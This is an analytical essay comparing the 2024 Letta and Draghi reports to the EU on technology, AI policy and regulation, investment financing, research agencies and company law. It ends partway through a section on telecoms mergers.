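# The Letta and Draghi reports of 2024 compared on technology and AI

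## What are the two reports, and why does each say Europe fell behind in technology?

In 2024 two former Italian prime ministers each wrote a report for the European Union on its economy. Enrico Letta, prime minister in 2013–14 and president of the Jacques Delors Institute, wrote about the EU's single market and presented his report in April. Mario Draghi, prime minister in 2021–22 and before that president of the European Central Bank, wrote about competitiveness and published his in September. Both worry that the EU economy has grown more slowly than the American one for decades and that few of the world's leading digital companies are European, but they explain the lag differently.

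### Who asked for the reports

In June 2023 the European Council, where the heads of state or government of the member countries set the EU's direction, called for an independent, high-level report on the future of the single market. Spain and Belgium, successive holders of the EU's rotating presidency, followed up on the request, and according to European Sources Online the EU institutions and the member states then asked Letta to write the report. He spent most of September 2023 to April 2024 travelling. *Much more than a Market* (Letta, 2024) reports more than 400 meetings in 65 European cities, with all the national governments, trade unions, business associations and citizens' groups. The report, which is 146 pages long according to Machado's *The Future of the Single Market*, went to the EU's leaders at their special summit of 17–18 April 2024.

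Draghi wrote his report solely at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes its laws. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked him for it in September 2023. The Commission's page for *The future of European competitiveness* describes the report as his personal vision. Draghi presented it on 9 September 2024 (Euronews, 2024). It has two volumes, and Part A sets out a strategy. In *The Draghi and Letta Reports*, a review for the *Journal of Common Market Studies*, the economist Daniel Gros (2025) describes Part B as more than 300 pages of analysis and recommendations on ten sectors and five policies that cut across them. He takes Letta's main audience to be the member states and Draghi's to be the Commission.

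Letta and Draghi prepared their reports at the same time and divided the work between them. Letta writes that he meant his report partly as a contribution to Draghi's. *The future of European competitiveness* (Draghi, 2024) has no chapter on the single market, an omission Draghi explains by pointing to Letta's analysis. Draghi is brief on market integration because of this division of labour, but he still lists full implementation of the single market as the first building block of his strategy.

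### The single market

The single market is the area in which goods, services, people and capital can move between EU countries, known as the "four freedoms". Jacques Delors, then president of the Commission, presented the plan for it in 1985. Governments harmonised national rules and, where rules still differed, agreed to recognise one another's, so that a product lawful in one country could be sold in the rest.

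The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) counts 447 million consumers in the single market today, up from 345 million people in 1993, and reports estimates that put the market's benefits at 8–9% of the EU's gross domestic product (GDP). According to a figure Draghi cites, the remaining trade frictions cost the EU around 10% of potential GDP. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that completing the market would bring about as much benefit as it already provides.

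### Letta: a market built for a smaller world

Letta traces Europe's lag in technology to the original design of the single market. Governments left out finance, energy and electronic communications because they thought these sectors were too strategic to give up national control. The exclusion protected domestic companies in the world of Delors's original plan, when China and India together made up less than 5% of the global economy. Letta argues that it now holds the same companies back. An operator that develops in one of 27 national markets tends to stay the size of that market, while its American and Chinese rivals develop in continent-sized ones.

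Letta's starkest figures are on telecommunications. The average European operator serves 5 million subscribers, against 107 million in the United States and 467 million in China. Letta connects this to low investment in networks: adjusted for GDP, telecoms investment per head in 2021 was €104 in Europe, €110 in China, €150 in the United States and €260 in Japan. But Chinese operators are more than ninety times the size of European ones and invested barely more per head, so size alone cannot explain investment. Letta also grants that liberalisation brought in new operators and lowered prices, and that European users did better on price than Americans. He reports, with some sympathy, the industry's complaint that the same policy let in too many small operators for any of them to afford the next generation of networks.

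Letta then extends his argument from these three sectors to technology in general. He writes that European companies have a "stunning size deficit", which he blames for weak innovation, productivity and job creation. Because finance is split along national lines, savings flow to other economies. Europe also has plenty of data, expertise and start-ups, Letta writes, but no cohesive industrial base to use them, so its companies depend on technology from elsewhere, and foreign companies may end up profiting from European knowledge. He credits the EU's digital laws with preventing 27 separate sets of national rules, but adds that rules alone will not produce innovation. He proposes a fifth freedom because the existing four, designed for an economy of goods and services, leave out knowledge.

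Letta measures Europe's lag by GDP per head. The American and European economies were of comparable size in 1993, but by 2022 GDP per head had risen by almost 60% in the United States and by less than 30% in Europe, or roughly 1.6% a year against 0.9% at most. These figures show a gap but don't establish that the design of the single market caused it. Finance, energy and telecommunications were already organised nationally in 1993, when the two economies were level, and Letta himself writes that energy markets have integrated a good deal since. Excluding these sectors from the single market can therefore explain the divergence only in combination with something that changed later. Letta suggests that competitors abroad grew to continental scale, which left Europe's national markets too small. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation depend as much on events abroad as on the choice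 in the 1980s to exclude these sectors.

### Draghi: a missed wave and a trap

Draghi begins with labour productivity, the value that an hour of work produces. EU productivity, measured here using eleven member states, rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, but has since fallen below 80%. The reversal coincided with the arrival of the internet. Draghi attributes it to Europe missing the first digital revolution, as it created few of the new technology companies and its other industries were slow to adopt their products.

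Draghi supports this with a calculation that excludes the main information and communication technology sectors, meaning the manufacture of computers and electronics plus information and communication services. From 2000 to 2019, productivity in the rest of the economy grew by 0.8% a year in the United States and 0.6% in Europe. The European figure covers only ten countries, and productivity in the EU as a whole grew 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points faster than in those ten, which would close the gap. On this evidence, the rest of the European economy kept pace, and the excluded sectors account for nearly all of Europe's lag in productivity growth.

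Draghi notes a weakness in the method. American finance and professional services also became more productive quickly, in good part because they adopted digital tools, but the calculation counts those gains under those sectors. Digital technology therefore probably contributed more than the figures suggest. This matters for policy because a country can use software well without producing it, and the calculation cannot separate what Europe lost by not making the technology from what it lost by not using it.

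Draghi attributes Europe's failure to catch up afterwards to the "middle technology trap", a phrase from a report by economists earlier in 2024. *EU Innovation Policy* (Fuest, Gros and colleagues, 2024) used it to describe how the same companies, mostly carmakers, had dominated European innovation for over twenty years. Draghi describes the trap as a loop. European companies specialise in mature technologies, which offer little room for breakthroughs, so the companies spend less on research. With little research in new fields, no new industries arise to draw money and people away from the old ones, and the specialisation persists.

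The lists of top spenders support his argument. In the United States, the three companies that spent most on research and innovation were in cars and pharmaceuticals in the 2000s, software and hardware in the 2010s, and the digital sector in the 2020s. In Europe, carmakers have led throughout. Relative to GDP, EU companies together spent about half as much on research and innovation as American companies in 2021. *Draghi's Report*, the foreword published on its own (Draghi, 2024), gives the shortfall as €270 billion.

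The Draghi report finds that Europe has more trouble funding risky projects, commercialising inventions and keeping successful companies than producing ideas. The EU filed 17% of the world's patent applications in 2021, compared with 21% for the United States and 25% for China. Relative to GDP, European governments also spend about as much on research and innovation as the American government does. But only a tenth of that public money is spent through the EU, so most of it is divided into national portions too small for the riskiest projects. Only about a third of the inventions that European universities and research institutes patent ever reach commercial use. Successful companies also often leave. Of 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of over $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States.

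How far Europe has fallen behind depends on the measure, and Draghi gives several. At constant prices, the gap between EU and American GDP doubled from slightly more than 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023. Adjusted for purchasing power, it was 12%. The gap per head, with the same adjustment, grew from 31% to 34%, and lower productivity explains about 70% of it. That three-point increase over two decades suggests a much milder decline than Letta's 60% against 30%, but Letta's comparison starts nine years earlier and probably uses a different price basis. Draghi warns that such gaps are only indicative. The fall in EU productivity relative to the United States since 1995 is stronger evidence for his case.

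### Where the two explanations meet and part

The two reports' explanations overlap on why young European companies struggle to grow. Draghi thinks Europe's shortage of venture capital, the money that investors put into risky young companies, is at least partly a result of start-ups' limited prospects for growth, though it is often blamed for keeping them small. He argues that the single market remains fragmented in the areas that matter to innovative companies, so expanding across Europe promises less than expanding across the United States. As a result, companies look for less money in Europe and investors supply less. He describes a "cascading effect" in which fragmentation sends fast-growing companies overseas, their departure leaves fewer projects to finance, and capital markets stay underdeveloped. The unfinished single market that Letta describes is therefore one of the causes in Draghi's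 explanation. Both reports also use mobile networks as an example. Draghi counts 34 groups running them in the EU and a handful in the United States or China, and puts this down in part to the authorities' dislike of mergers.

The reports disagree about the original cause. Letta blames a flaw in the market's design and argues that fixing it should let companies grow. Draghi blames what European companies specialise in, which a larger home market does not change by itself. Draghi's explanation is stronger for digital technology, since software was not among the three sectors that governments held back. Online services belong to the market for services, which was formally open from the beginning. But Letta also says that services still face serious barriers between member states. ELIAMEP, a Greek think tank, relays from his report the Commission's finding that around 60% of the barriers to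 services identified in 2002 still exist. His case on software therefore rests more on promises that governments did not keep than on the sectors they left out.

Draghi also puts more emphasis on foreign rivals than Letta does. He reports that China now competes directly with euro-area exporters in close to 40% of sectors, up from 25% in 2002, and that the EU's share of global technology revenues fell from 22% to 18% between 2013 and 2023 while the American share rose from 30% to 38%. He was blunter in a speech on 16 April 2024 than in the report, saying that other powers were steering investment to their own advantage "and at our expense", according to Eunews. Letta treats the same rivals mainly as a reason to complete the single market, and he is wary of imitating them. He writes that not every European company needs to be bigger, and that none should grow by undermining fair competition.

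### Counting words

Gros measured these differences in emphasis by counting how often each report uses a set of economic policy terms (25 according to his text, 27 in his appendix). He expressed each count as a share of all the terms counted in that report, to adjust for Draghi's greater length. The United States and China together make up 11.8% of the counted terms in Draghi and 1.5% in Letta. "Innovation" makes up 10.5% in Draghi and 4.3% in Letta, while "social" makes up 1.4% in Draghi and 5.8% in Letta. "Software" appears 45 times in Draghi and never in Letta.

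"AI" appears 238 times in the Draghi report and 30 times in the Letta report, nearly eight times as often. Most of this difference is due to length. "AI" makes up 4.0% of Draghi's 5,953 counted terms and 1.1% of Letta's 2,691, a ratio of about 3.6. That ratio still slightly overstates the contrast, because a fifth of Letta's counted terms are "single market", the subject he was asked to write about. Excluding that phrase from both totals gives shares of 4.1% and 1.4%, a ratio of about 2.9.

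Draghi writes about AI roughly three times as much as Letta, relative to the other topics he covers. This is partly because Draghi's sector chapters include boxes on the uses of AI in each industry, which raise the count but may not add an argument. Counting "AI" also misses relevant passages on data, computing or research that don't use the word. Warnings, proposals and passing mentions all count the same, so the count doesn't show whether the two men disagree about AI or what either would do about it.

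## What does each report say about AI and the rules that govern it?

Letta and Draghi both expect Europe to do better at applying AI in particular industries than at building the most powerful general models, which mostly come from the United States. They differ more on how to achieve this. Letta wants to free up the knowledge, data and computing power that AI depends on, and he regards the EU's digital laws as a good start. Draghi wants a planned programme for ten industries, and he thinks some of those laws hinder it.

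### Letta's fifth freedom

Letta's AI proposals are part of his fifth freedom, which would add research, innovation, data, skills, knowledge and education to the existing four. According to *Research, innovation and data*, by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, Delors raised the idea in 1989 and Janez Potočnik, then the EU's research commissioner, raised it again in 2007. Bruegel credits Letta with going further than either by ranking innovation above the other four freedoms, because their success depends on it.

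Letta bases the fifth freedom on Title XIX of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers research, technology and space. Its Article 179 already commits the EU to a research area in which researchers, scientific knowledge and technology "circulate freely", and Article 182 lets the EU's legislators pass laws to bring it about. The fifth freedom therefore doesn't need a new treaty, but on this basis it would be legally weaker than the other four. A company can rely on the treaty in a national court if a member state keeps its goods out, but a researcher has no comparable right under Article 179, which sets an aim for policy.

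In practice the fifth freedom would be a set of laws and programmes. Letta proposes a European Knowledge Commons, a central digital platform where citizens and businesses could use publicly funded research, datasets and teaching material. He wants non-personal data, such as machine readings, to flow freely between countries. He also proposes shared "data spaces" for key sectors, sandboxes for data regulation and easier movement for researchers. His example is the European Health Data Space, a law that was close to adoption when he wrote. It lets patients' records move between medical providers and creates an EU-wide pool of health data for research.

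In *Enrico Letta's report*, a comment for the think tank Centre for European Reform, Berg and Meyers (2024) say that putting innovation on a par with the other freedoms is mostly a "rhetorical flourish", though they think Letta has identified Europe's most urgent problem. Their more substantial criticism is that he says a lot about open public infrastructure but little about why a private company would pay for research. Encouraging companies to do so might require stronger intellectual property rights, which would conflict with the open knowledge he wants.

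Bruegel questions what barriers the new freedom would remove. The other freedoms remove barriers at borders, but researchers and research projects face hardly any of these inside the EU. Few restrict the movement of data either, and most of those that remain apply to administrative and tax records. Bruegel argues that the real obstacle is companies' reluctance to share the data they collect, even with the customers who generated it. In Bruegel's view, the EU's Data Act of 2023 made this worse by giving device manufacturers exclusive rights to license the data and set its price. A fifth freedom with legal force would have to cut back such rights.

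That would be a much bigger change than an online library of public research, and companies would fight it. The objection from Berg and Meyers also applies, since Bruegel too accepts that private profit from innovation pays for most research. The two criticisms are compatible only if the law treats different kinds of knowledge differently, and Letta's freedom covers both tractor data and laboratory results. A tractor produces data as a by-product, so the manufacturer would probably still build tractors without exclusive rights to the data, but a laboratory result may not exist unless somebody expects to profit from it.

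### AI as data plus computing power

In a passage headed "Data, AI and beyond", Letta says that progress in AI comes from access to data and computing power. This connects AI to the single market, because when data and computers are divided among companies and countries, nobody in Europe can use all of them to train AI. Joining them up should therefore produce better AI. For computing power, he looks to shared networks such as EuroHPC, the EU's joint programme of publicly funded supercomputers.

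Letta concedes that companies outside the EU have developed the most powerful models. He argues that Europe can still win the race to make the most of AI applications and believes it can be a leading hub for AI innovation.

Bruegel doubts both EuroHPC's computers and the bet on applications. EuroHPC's centralised public management suits academic research, but AI start-ups need specialised processors and capacity that they can expand quickly. Governments also cannot match the big platforms' spending. A company that builds applications on someone else's model may have to compete with the model's owner and must pay whatever fees the owner charges. This is a particular problem for Letta, who wants to stop foreign companies from profiting from European knowledge. Each time a customer uses a European application that runs on an American model, part of the revenue goes to the United States.

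Berg and Meyers point to Europe's poor record of copying American successes in search engines, payment systems and cloud computing, and suggest that it would gain more from spreading foreign technology through its economy. They think Letta is right to focus on applications, but that his wish to reduce dependence on American AI undermines this approach.

### How far behind Draghi found Europe

The Draghi report has far more numbers than the Letta report. Its AI proposals fill a chapter of Part B, available from the European Commission's *The Draghi report on EU competitiveness* page. The figures are from 2024 or earlier, so they show the situation Draghi was responding to, not where Europe stands now.

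The United States had produced 73% of the foundation models developed since 2017, China 15%, and the EU and the rest of the world the other 12%. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Investors put an estimated $8 billion of venture capital into AI in the EU in 2023, against $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. The gap between the EU and the United States was much larger than the difference in the size of their economies. It was wider still for the most advanced generative models, for which Draghi cites an estimate from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, of €0.2 billion in the EU and $21.5 billion in the United States.

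Only 11% of EU companies used AI, against a target of 75% for 2030. Unlike the other figures, this one measures use, and a European manufacturer can use a model built elsewhere. Draghi attributes the low use to company size. In 2023, 30% of large EU businesses had adopted AI, compared with 7% of small and medium-sized ones. A large company can spread the fixed cost over more revenue, and it has more data and more skilled managers. Draghi again blames the fragmented single market for keeping companies small.

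Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 65% of the European market for cloud computing, the renting of computing power and software over the internet. European providers' share had fallen below 16% by 2021, and the largest of them, Deutsche Telekom, had 2%. Draghi considers this market largely lost because it demands huge and continuous investment and the biggest providers have the lowest costs. The loss matters for AI because American model developers owe much of their strength to these cloud companies, as OpenAI did to its partnership with Microsoft.

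Draghi is more hopeful about AI built for one industry, which he calls vertical AI. Almost half of the world's more than 1,000 service robot suppliers were European, and three EuroHPC supercomputers, in Finland, Italy and Spain, ranked among the world's ten fastest. But scientists had used most of that computing capacity, and having fast computers for physics did not guarantee that start-ups could quickly get time to train models.

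### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

Draghi wants to put his remedies into one law, an "EU Cloud and AI Development Act". (A Commission proposal for a law of that name followed in June 2026, with the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) to support it.)

It would begin with computing power. EuroHPC would reserve more capacity for training AI and add cloud services and storage. It would also support the stages after training, when developers adapt a model and customers run it. Public and private computers would work together in what Draghi calls a "federated AI model", so that developers could train models across several sites. This addresses part of Bruegel's complaint about EuroHPC, but not the part about money. Draghi reports that the cost of training a frontier model had been growing two- to threefold a year and could reach $10 billion by the end of the decade.

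Draghi proposes that public computing centres help pay for their expansion by giving small companies computer time in exchange for equity options, royalties or dividends. The centres would reinvest the proceeds in capacity and maintenance. This would appeal to a start-up with no cash, but one with good prospects can often raise money and buy its computing elsewhere without giving the state a stake. The centres could therefore end up with shares mainly in companies that private investors had turned down. Draghi would have companies compete for the computer time, which might help if the centres are good at choosing among them.

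The second large element is a "Vertical AI Priorities Plan" for ten industries: cars and mobility, advanced manufacturing and robotics, energy, telecoms, agriculture, aerospace, defence, environmental forecasting, pharmaceuticals, and healthcare. Companies in each industry would contribute data freely to train shared models. In return they would get EU funding, protection from antitrust enforcement and room to experiment.

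Draghi describes a "CERN-like AI incubator" that would coordinate the work across many industrial projects. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund together, but the incubator would not be one big laboratory building one big model. Draghi wants a coordinator because no single European company has all the pieces. For example, to test on a computer whether a factory could make a new product, somebody has to replicate the factory, its robots and its processes, and then run an AI algorithm on top. The manufacturer, the robot maker and the AI developer each hold one part, and without early coordination nobody develops the product. In the United States, a large cloud company might assemble the parts itself.

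Draghi says that coordination on this scale could let European companies compete with those giants. This is hard to reconcile with Part A, where he writes that it is too late to build systematic challengers to the big American cloud providers. The claim is more plausible if it is limited to industrial AI.

Draghi would reduce Europe's technological dependence only in selected areas. As a compromise on cloud services, he proposes that governments buy them under one EU-wide policy that keeps security and encryption under European control but lets European providers use the latest American technology. He also wants low trade barriers with the United States for digital goods and services, to guarantee access to the newest AI models and processors.

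### How the scheme would work for medicines

Pharmaceuticals are an example of how the parts work together. The Draghi report lists drug discovery, treatments for rare diseases, more precise immunotherapy and much shorter clinical trials as uses of AI in this industry. A hypothetical group of European drug companies might want a model to predict which patients with a rare disease will respond to a treatment. Each company has run a few small trials, but none has data on enough patients.

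The incubator, managed independently of the companies, would first help define the problem. The EU would then finance a sectoral AI laboratory, where research institutes, drug companies and AI developers would build a model for the industry. The companies would put their trial data into a protected environment, and the competition authorities would not treat this as collusion. Hospital records could come through the European Health Data Space. A start-up in the group would train the model on a EuroHPC machine and promise the computing centre a royalty.

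Once the laboratory had a working model, the EU would run a "grand challenge" to turn it into a product. Several teams would compete, and at each stage the organisers would eliminate some and give the rest more money. Meanwhile, the teams could test their products under supervision in a regulatory sandbox and tell regulators which rules had caused trouble.

The plan's weak point is getting companies to share their data. Immunity from antitrust law removes a legal risk, but a drug company may still keep its trial results to itself simply because it paid for them and its rivals did not. The bargain could still work for rare diseases, since every company has too little data to succeed alone. For a common disease, the company with the most data would have the most useful data to share but the least reason to join. The royalty would also arrive long after the computing centre needs new processors,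 because a new medicine usually takes many years to reach patients.

### Jobs, rights and dependence

Draghi treats AI as both a threat to Europe's social model and a way to pay for it. He cites a survey in which almost 70% of respondents favoured government restrictions on AI to protect jobs. But he also had evidence that European occupations more exposed to AI had tended to increase their share of employment. He warns that this may not last, because businesses were only beginning to learn how to use the technology. He cites American research which found that large language models could affect at least half the tasks of almost 20% of workers, and that higher-skilled jobs were probably more exposed than in earlier waves of computerisation.

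Draghi's response to the survey respondents' worry about losing jobs is to recommend training. He cites a study in which AI assistance made all workers more productive, especially the less experienced. That is encouraging for people who keep their jobs, but it doesn't settle whether employers will need as many workers.

Letta and Draghi also both see dependence on foreign technology as a danger. Draghi fears that Europe will come to rely completely on AI models designed abroad, first for general purposes and then in industries such as cars, banking and health. Letta makes a similar point about strategic autonomy, and Bruegel reports that he wants ethical guidelines and compliance standards to accompany the development of AI. In his chapter on AI, Draghi discusses fundamental rights and product safety mainly as things that regulation protects, alongside the cost of protecting them.

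### Foundations or obstacles

Letta treats the main digital laws as foundations to build on. Berg and Meyers list the ones he calls "crucial steps": the GDPR, which governs personal data; the AI Act of 2024, which places stricter duties on riskier systems; the Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act, which regulate online platforms; and two laws on data sharing. They find his view unexpected, given the many complaints that the laws are complex and legally uncertain. Bruegel thinks his optimism about AI is hard to reconcile with the compliance costs that the AI Act will impose on small developers. To address the laws' limits, Letta proposes adding the fifth freedom to them, while Draghi proposes cutting them back.

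Draghi calls the ambitions of the GDPR and the AI Act "commendable" but objects to their complexity. National authorities apply the GDPR differently, and it overlaps with the AI Act and may be inconsistent with it. Companies unsure what the law requires may hold back, so Europeans could miss early AI innovations. Limits on storing and processing data also make it harder to assemble large training sets. Draghi adds that compliance is hardest on small companies, since only large ones, which are often not European, can easily bear the cost.

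Draghi's argument that EU rules hold back AI is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. He counts about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, but these counts don't measure the rules' costs. He is describing a risk from the AI Act, which can't have caused the lag in models and investment that he documents because it entered into force in August 2024, a month before he published. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and could have contributed, but his figures don't separate its effect from those of the shortage of capital or the fragmented market.

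One of Draghi's criticisms of the AI Act is weak. The Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and he objects that some state-of-the-art models already exceed this threshold. But the threshold is meant to catch the most powerful models, so one would expect some to exceed it. The criticism also has little to do with his own plan, which relies on smaller models for single industries.

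Draghi's complaint about overlapping rules is stronger, as the medicines example shows. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, which would cover much of drug discovery. But if a research group built its model into a device that adjusts a patient's dose, the device would normally count as high-risk, and the group would have to comply with the AI Act, the law on medical devices and the GDPR all at once. Draghi expects AI to transform pharmaceuticals through this kind of product.

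He then describes an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards before a product reaches the market and lighter rules that encourage investment. Yet he wants the lighter rules "without lowering consumer standards", which would leave little to trade off. Most of his subsequent recommendations avoid the choice, since removing a duplicate requirement or getting 27 countries to enforce the GDPR in the same way need not weaken protection. His chapter on AI gives little guidance on the hard cases, which are safeguards that are costly but also do some good.

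Sandboxes are Draghi's main practical tool. The AI Act already provides for national ones, and he wants the EU to harmonise them so that companies don't face different conditions in each country. Letta also proposes sandboxes, but for data regulation. Draghi would also have the EU carry out a fast review of the main AI rules, for example every three years, because the technology can quickly make them obsolete. By his count, the EU takes 19 months on average to agree a new law, so amending the rules after a review could take more than half of the three years before the next review.

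Draghi criticises the GDPR and the AI Act, but on one point he relies on them much as Letta does, as a common standard that keeps the market undivided. He wants a cloud provider approved in one member state to be able to sell in all of them, and he would forbid governments to add protection requirements beyond those two laws. He also suggests that computing centres which comply with European rules could be a selling point for start-ups.

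Draghi was much harsher about this legislation when he presented the report than in the written chapter. ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, quotes him as saying that "we are killing our companies". In the chapter, he writes that the rules "can undermine" AI development and asks for them to be simpler, consistent and regularly reviewed.

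## How would each report pay for technology and help companies grow?

Letta and Draghi agree that Europeans save a lot and that too little of the money reaches innovative European companies. Letta focuses on redirecting those savings. Draghi wants that too, but he also estimates how much Europe needs to invest and concludes that private money won't cover it.

### Letta's Savings and Investments Union

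Europeans hold about €33 trillion in private savings. Households keep much of this in banks because they prefer cash to market investments, according to Bruegel's *EU savers need a single-market place to invest* (2024). Letta reports that about €300 billion of these savings goes abroad each year, mainly to the United States. He proposes a Savings and Investments Union, an integrated EU capital market that would channel more savings into European investment.

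The EU had been trying to build such a market since 2015 under the name Capital Markets Union. Letta thinks the project stalled partly because people saw financial integration as an end in itself. It requires changes to national laws, such as those on insolvency, and few politicians will fight for those changes just to make finance more efficient. They might if voters could see that the money would pay for the green and digital transitions. Bruegel thinks the new name makes sense, since the old project delivered little in ten years. Berg and Meyers call this the most important part of Letta's report and the one that best explains what could persuade governments to act.

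This purpose doesn't remove the obstacles, though. The Atlantic Council's *The Enrico Letta Report* attributes the slow progress to national vested interests that resist common rules, and finds that Letta doesn't get to the root causes of the outflow. IE University lists several: American markets are deeper and offer higher returns, American asset managers handle much of Europe's money, and Europe's own markets are fragmented. Of these, Letta's plan addresses fragmentation most directly.

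Berg and Meyers give a more basic reason, which is that Europe saves more than it invests and runs a trade surplus. A region that sells more abroad than it buys must acquire foreign assets with the difference. If a German pension fund sells American shares and buys French ones from a French investor, that investor must then put the cash somewhere, and may choose America. Europe's total outflow falls only if Europeans invest more at home or save less. Europe therefore can't simply keep the €300 billion at home, but even if the outflow stayed the same, Letta's union could still be useful by moving money from bank deposits into young companies.

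Letta also proposes that member states put part of their state aid, meaning government support for particular companies, into EU-wide projects. If the share were a tenth, a government with €1 billion of state aid would put €100 million into common projects. The EU restricts state aid because it can distort competition between countries, and looser limits favour large countries with healthy budgets. Letta's scheme would make national subsidies less attractive and give poorer countries some benefit from richer ones' spending. But it would need the support of the countries that subsidise most, which would also pay the most into it.

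### Draghi's €800 billion

Draghi calls for at least €750–800 billion of extra investment a year, based on Commission estimates. This equals 4.4–4.7% of the EU's 2023 GDP and would raise investment from around 22% of GDP to around 27%. He compares this with the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme after the Second World War, which provided 1–2% of the recipients' GDP a year.

The total includes public and private money. As much as €450 billion of it would go to the energy transition, according to Chatham House's *Mario Draghi’s competitiveness report sets a political test for the EU* (2024). That leaves €300–350 billion for digital technology, defence and innovation together. Draghi blames Europe's lag mostly on digital technology, but more than half of the money would go to energy.

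The private sector has historically made about four-fifths of Europe's productive investment. In the Commission's model, the cost of capital would have to fall by about 2.5 percentage points for markets alone to deliver the same share of the increase in investment. Draghi expects better capital markets to lower it by substantially less. He supports integrating capital markets, but his main difference from Letta on money is that he thinks governments must also subsidise private investment and invest more themselves.

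Draghi expects growth to cover some of the public cost. In simulations by the Commission and the International Monetary Fund, the programme raises output by around 6% within 15 years. He says a 2% rise in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, could cover up to a third of the public spending. He considers 2% modest because Europe is 20% behind the United States on this measure. Governments would still have to find at least two-thirds of the money and start spending before the gains arrived.

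Draghi wants the EU to fund some of this jointly, including by issuing common debt, if political and institutional circumstances allow. He argues that countries spend too little on public goods such as breakthrough research, defence and electricity grids, because the benefits cross borders and each country gets only part of them. Gros complains that Draghi never says directly how much of the €800 billion the EU should borrow. Letta's ideas on EU borrowing also face a difficulty, because the EU cannot lawfully merge all of its existing borrowing, as Bruegel points out.

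### Does Europe need more investment or different investment?

Gros calls the €800 billion the report's least convincing part. He finds little in 300 pages of supporting analysis to explain why Europe needs this much on top of existing investment, or which projects it would finance. Soon after the report came out, Gros (2024) had already objected in *The EU’s latest proposal to save its economy* that the scale of the investment was the report's main innovation but made little sense unless its uses were known. The split between energy and other purposes only partly addresses this, because a total of €450 billion for energy doesn't identify specific projects.

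His second objection is that Europe doesn't invest less than America. In *What investment gap?*, Gros, Mengel and Presidente find that investment is a larger share of GDP in the EU than in the United States, both in total and for three of its components. They argue for better investment instead of more.

Total investment is a misleading measure of Europe's shortfall because it includes housing. The Draghi report leaves housing out and compares only productive investment, and on that measure Europe trails the United States. The gap is mainly in computing and communications equipment, software, databases and intellectual property.

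This reply supports Draghi's diagnosis but not necessarily his total. If the problem is what Europe invests in, it could invest in different things without investing more. Buti, Messori and colleagues accept that total investment has long been higher in the EU, and report that various commentators have concluded that innovative private investment should replace the traditional kind. But Europe can't make that switch quickly. Cancelling a new car factory doesn't create a software company, and extra spending on defence or power grids would add to existing investment rather than replace it. Some increase in the total therefore seems justified, but Gros is right that Draghi hasn't shown it should be €800 billion.

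### A European DARPA

Draghi is much more specific about research. He wants to turn the European Innovation Council, which funds new technologies, into an "ARPA-type agency". The model is DARPA, the American defence research agency, which Gros notes is credited with fostering the internet. The council's main programme for radically new technologies had €256 million for 2024, while DARPA had $4.1 billion and the other American agencies of this type had $2 billion.

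Draghi also objects that EU officials mostly run the council's programme. He wants project managers and people with a record at the frontier of innovation to run it instead. They would back high-risk projects, and applicants would face less paperwork. If the EU makes these reforms, he would double the budget of its whole research programme to €200 billion over seven years. That would cost roughly €14 billion more a year, or less than 2% of the total investment he calls for.

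Gros, who is very critical of the €800 billion, counts the agency among Draghi's "small, but significant steps" and regrets that it received little public attention. Europe may not be able to copy the whole arrangement, because DARPA works for a defence department that can buy what its projects produce, while Europe's defence ministries buy separately. A European agency might therefore fund an invention and still leave the inventor without a large first customer.

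### One set of rules, or a 28th

Funding does less to help a company grow if the company must adapt to 27 sets of rules to sell across the EU. Letta wants EU lawmakers to rely more on regulations, which apply directly in every country, and less on directives, which each country writes into its own law. Governments often add requirements in the process, a practice called gold-plating that Draghi also criticizes.

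Gros replies that directives were part of the bargain that created the single market. In the 1980s, governments gave up their vetoes on many of its laws, and in return directives left them some discretion over how to apply the rules. Letta would remove that discretion without offering anything in exchange. Regulations also don't guarantee uniformity. The GDPR is a regulation, yet Draghi complains that national authorities apply it differently.

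Letta's other route is a European Code of Business Law, which would leave national law in place. Companies could choose this 28th regime instead of one of the 27 national systems. Draghi's version is the "Innovative European Company", a legal status for innovative start-ups. It would give a start-up one digital identity that every member state recognised, and let it open subsidiaries across the EU without incorporating separately in each country.

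Draghi's version is open to fewer companies than Letta's but covers more areas of law. It would include company law, insolvency and "a few key aspects" of labour law and taxation, with more to follow. *Reinventing Europe's Single Market*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argues that Letta's regime should also cover tax and labour market policy. This would make it more useful, since a company with staff in five countries would otherwise still have to deal with five tax and employment systems. But governments guard these areas closely, so a broader regime would be harder to agree on.

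Gros doubts that either version will come soon or achieve much. Legal scholars were already debating the idea almost 60 years ago. The EU has had a partial example, the *societas europaea* or European company, for two decades, but very few large corporations have adopted it and neither report mentions it. Gros also expects a 28th regime to matter little to most small companies, because they sell mainly at home.

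The European company is an imperfect test of the new proposals. According to Gros, founders can create one only by combining at least two existing companies from different member states. This excludes new start-ups in a single country, which Draghi's proposed status is designed for. Gros's example is better evidence against a narrow regime that leaves most of a company's activity under national law, because the company then gains little from having a European legal form.

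Draghi would combine the new status with help at particular stages of growth. He wants larger incentives for "angels", people who invest their own money in very young companies, and a review of whether capital rules discourage insurers from investing in innovation. For companies that need larger sums, the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, would take more risk and invest alongside private funds. Draghi would also exempt small companies from rules that only large ones can comply with. That would help a start-up at first, but it might also discourage the company from outgrowing the exemption, one of the problems he identifies in existing rules.

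### Telecoms and mergers

Letta and Draghi both want larger telecoms operators. Letta would join up the 27 national markets so that operators could grow across borders. Draghi wants this too, but his changes to merger policy could also make it easier for two operators in the same country to combine.

Draghi puts the investment needed for full gigabit and 5G coverage at around €200 billion. He argues that each of the EU's 34 mobile operator groups spreads the fixed costs of its network over too few customers. His comparison of revenue and investment comes from ETNO, the operators' trade association, which has an interest in the conclusion.

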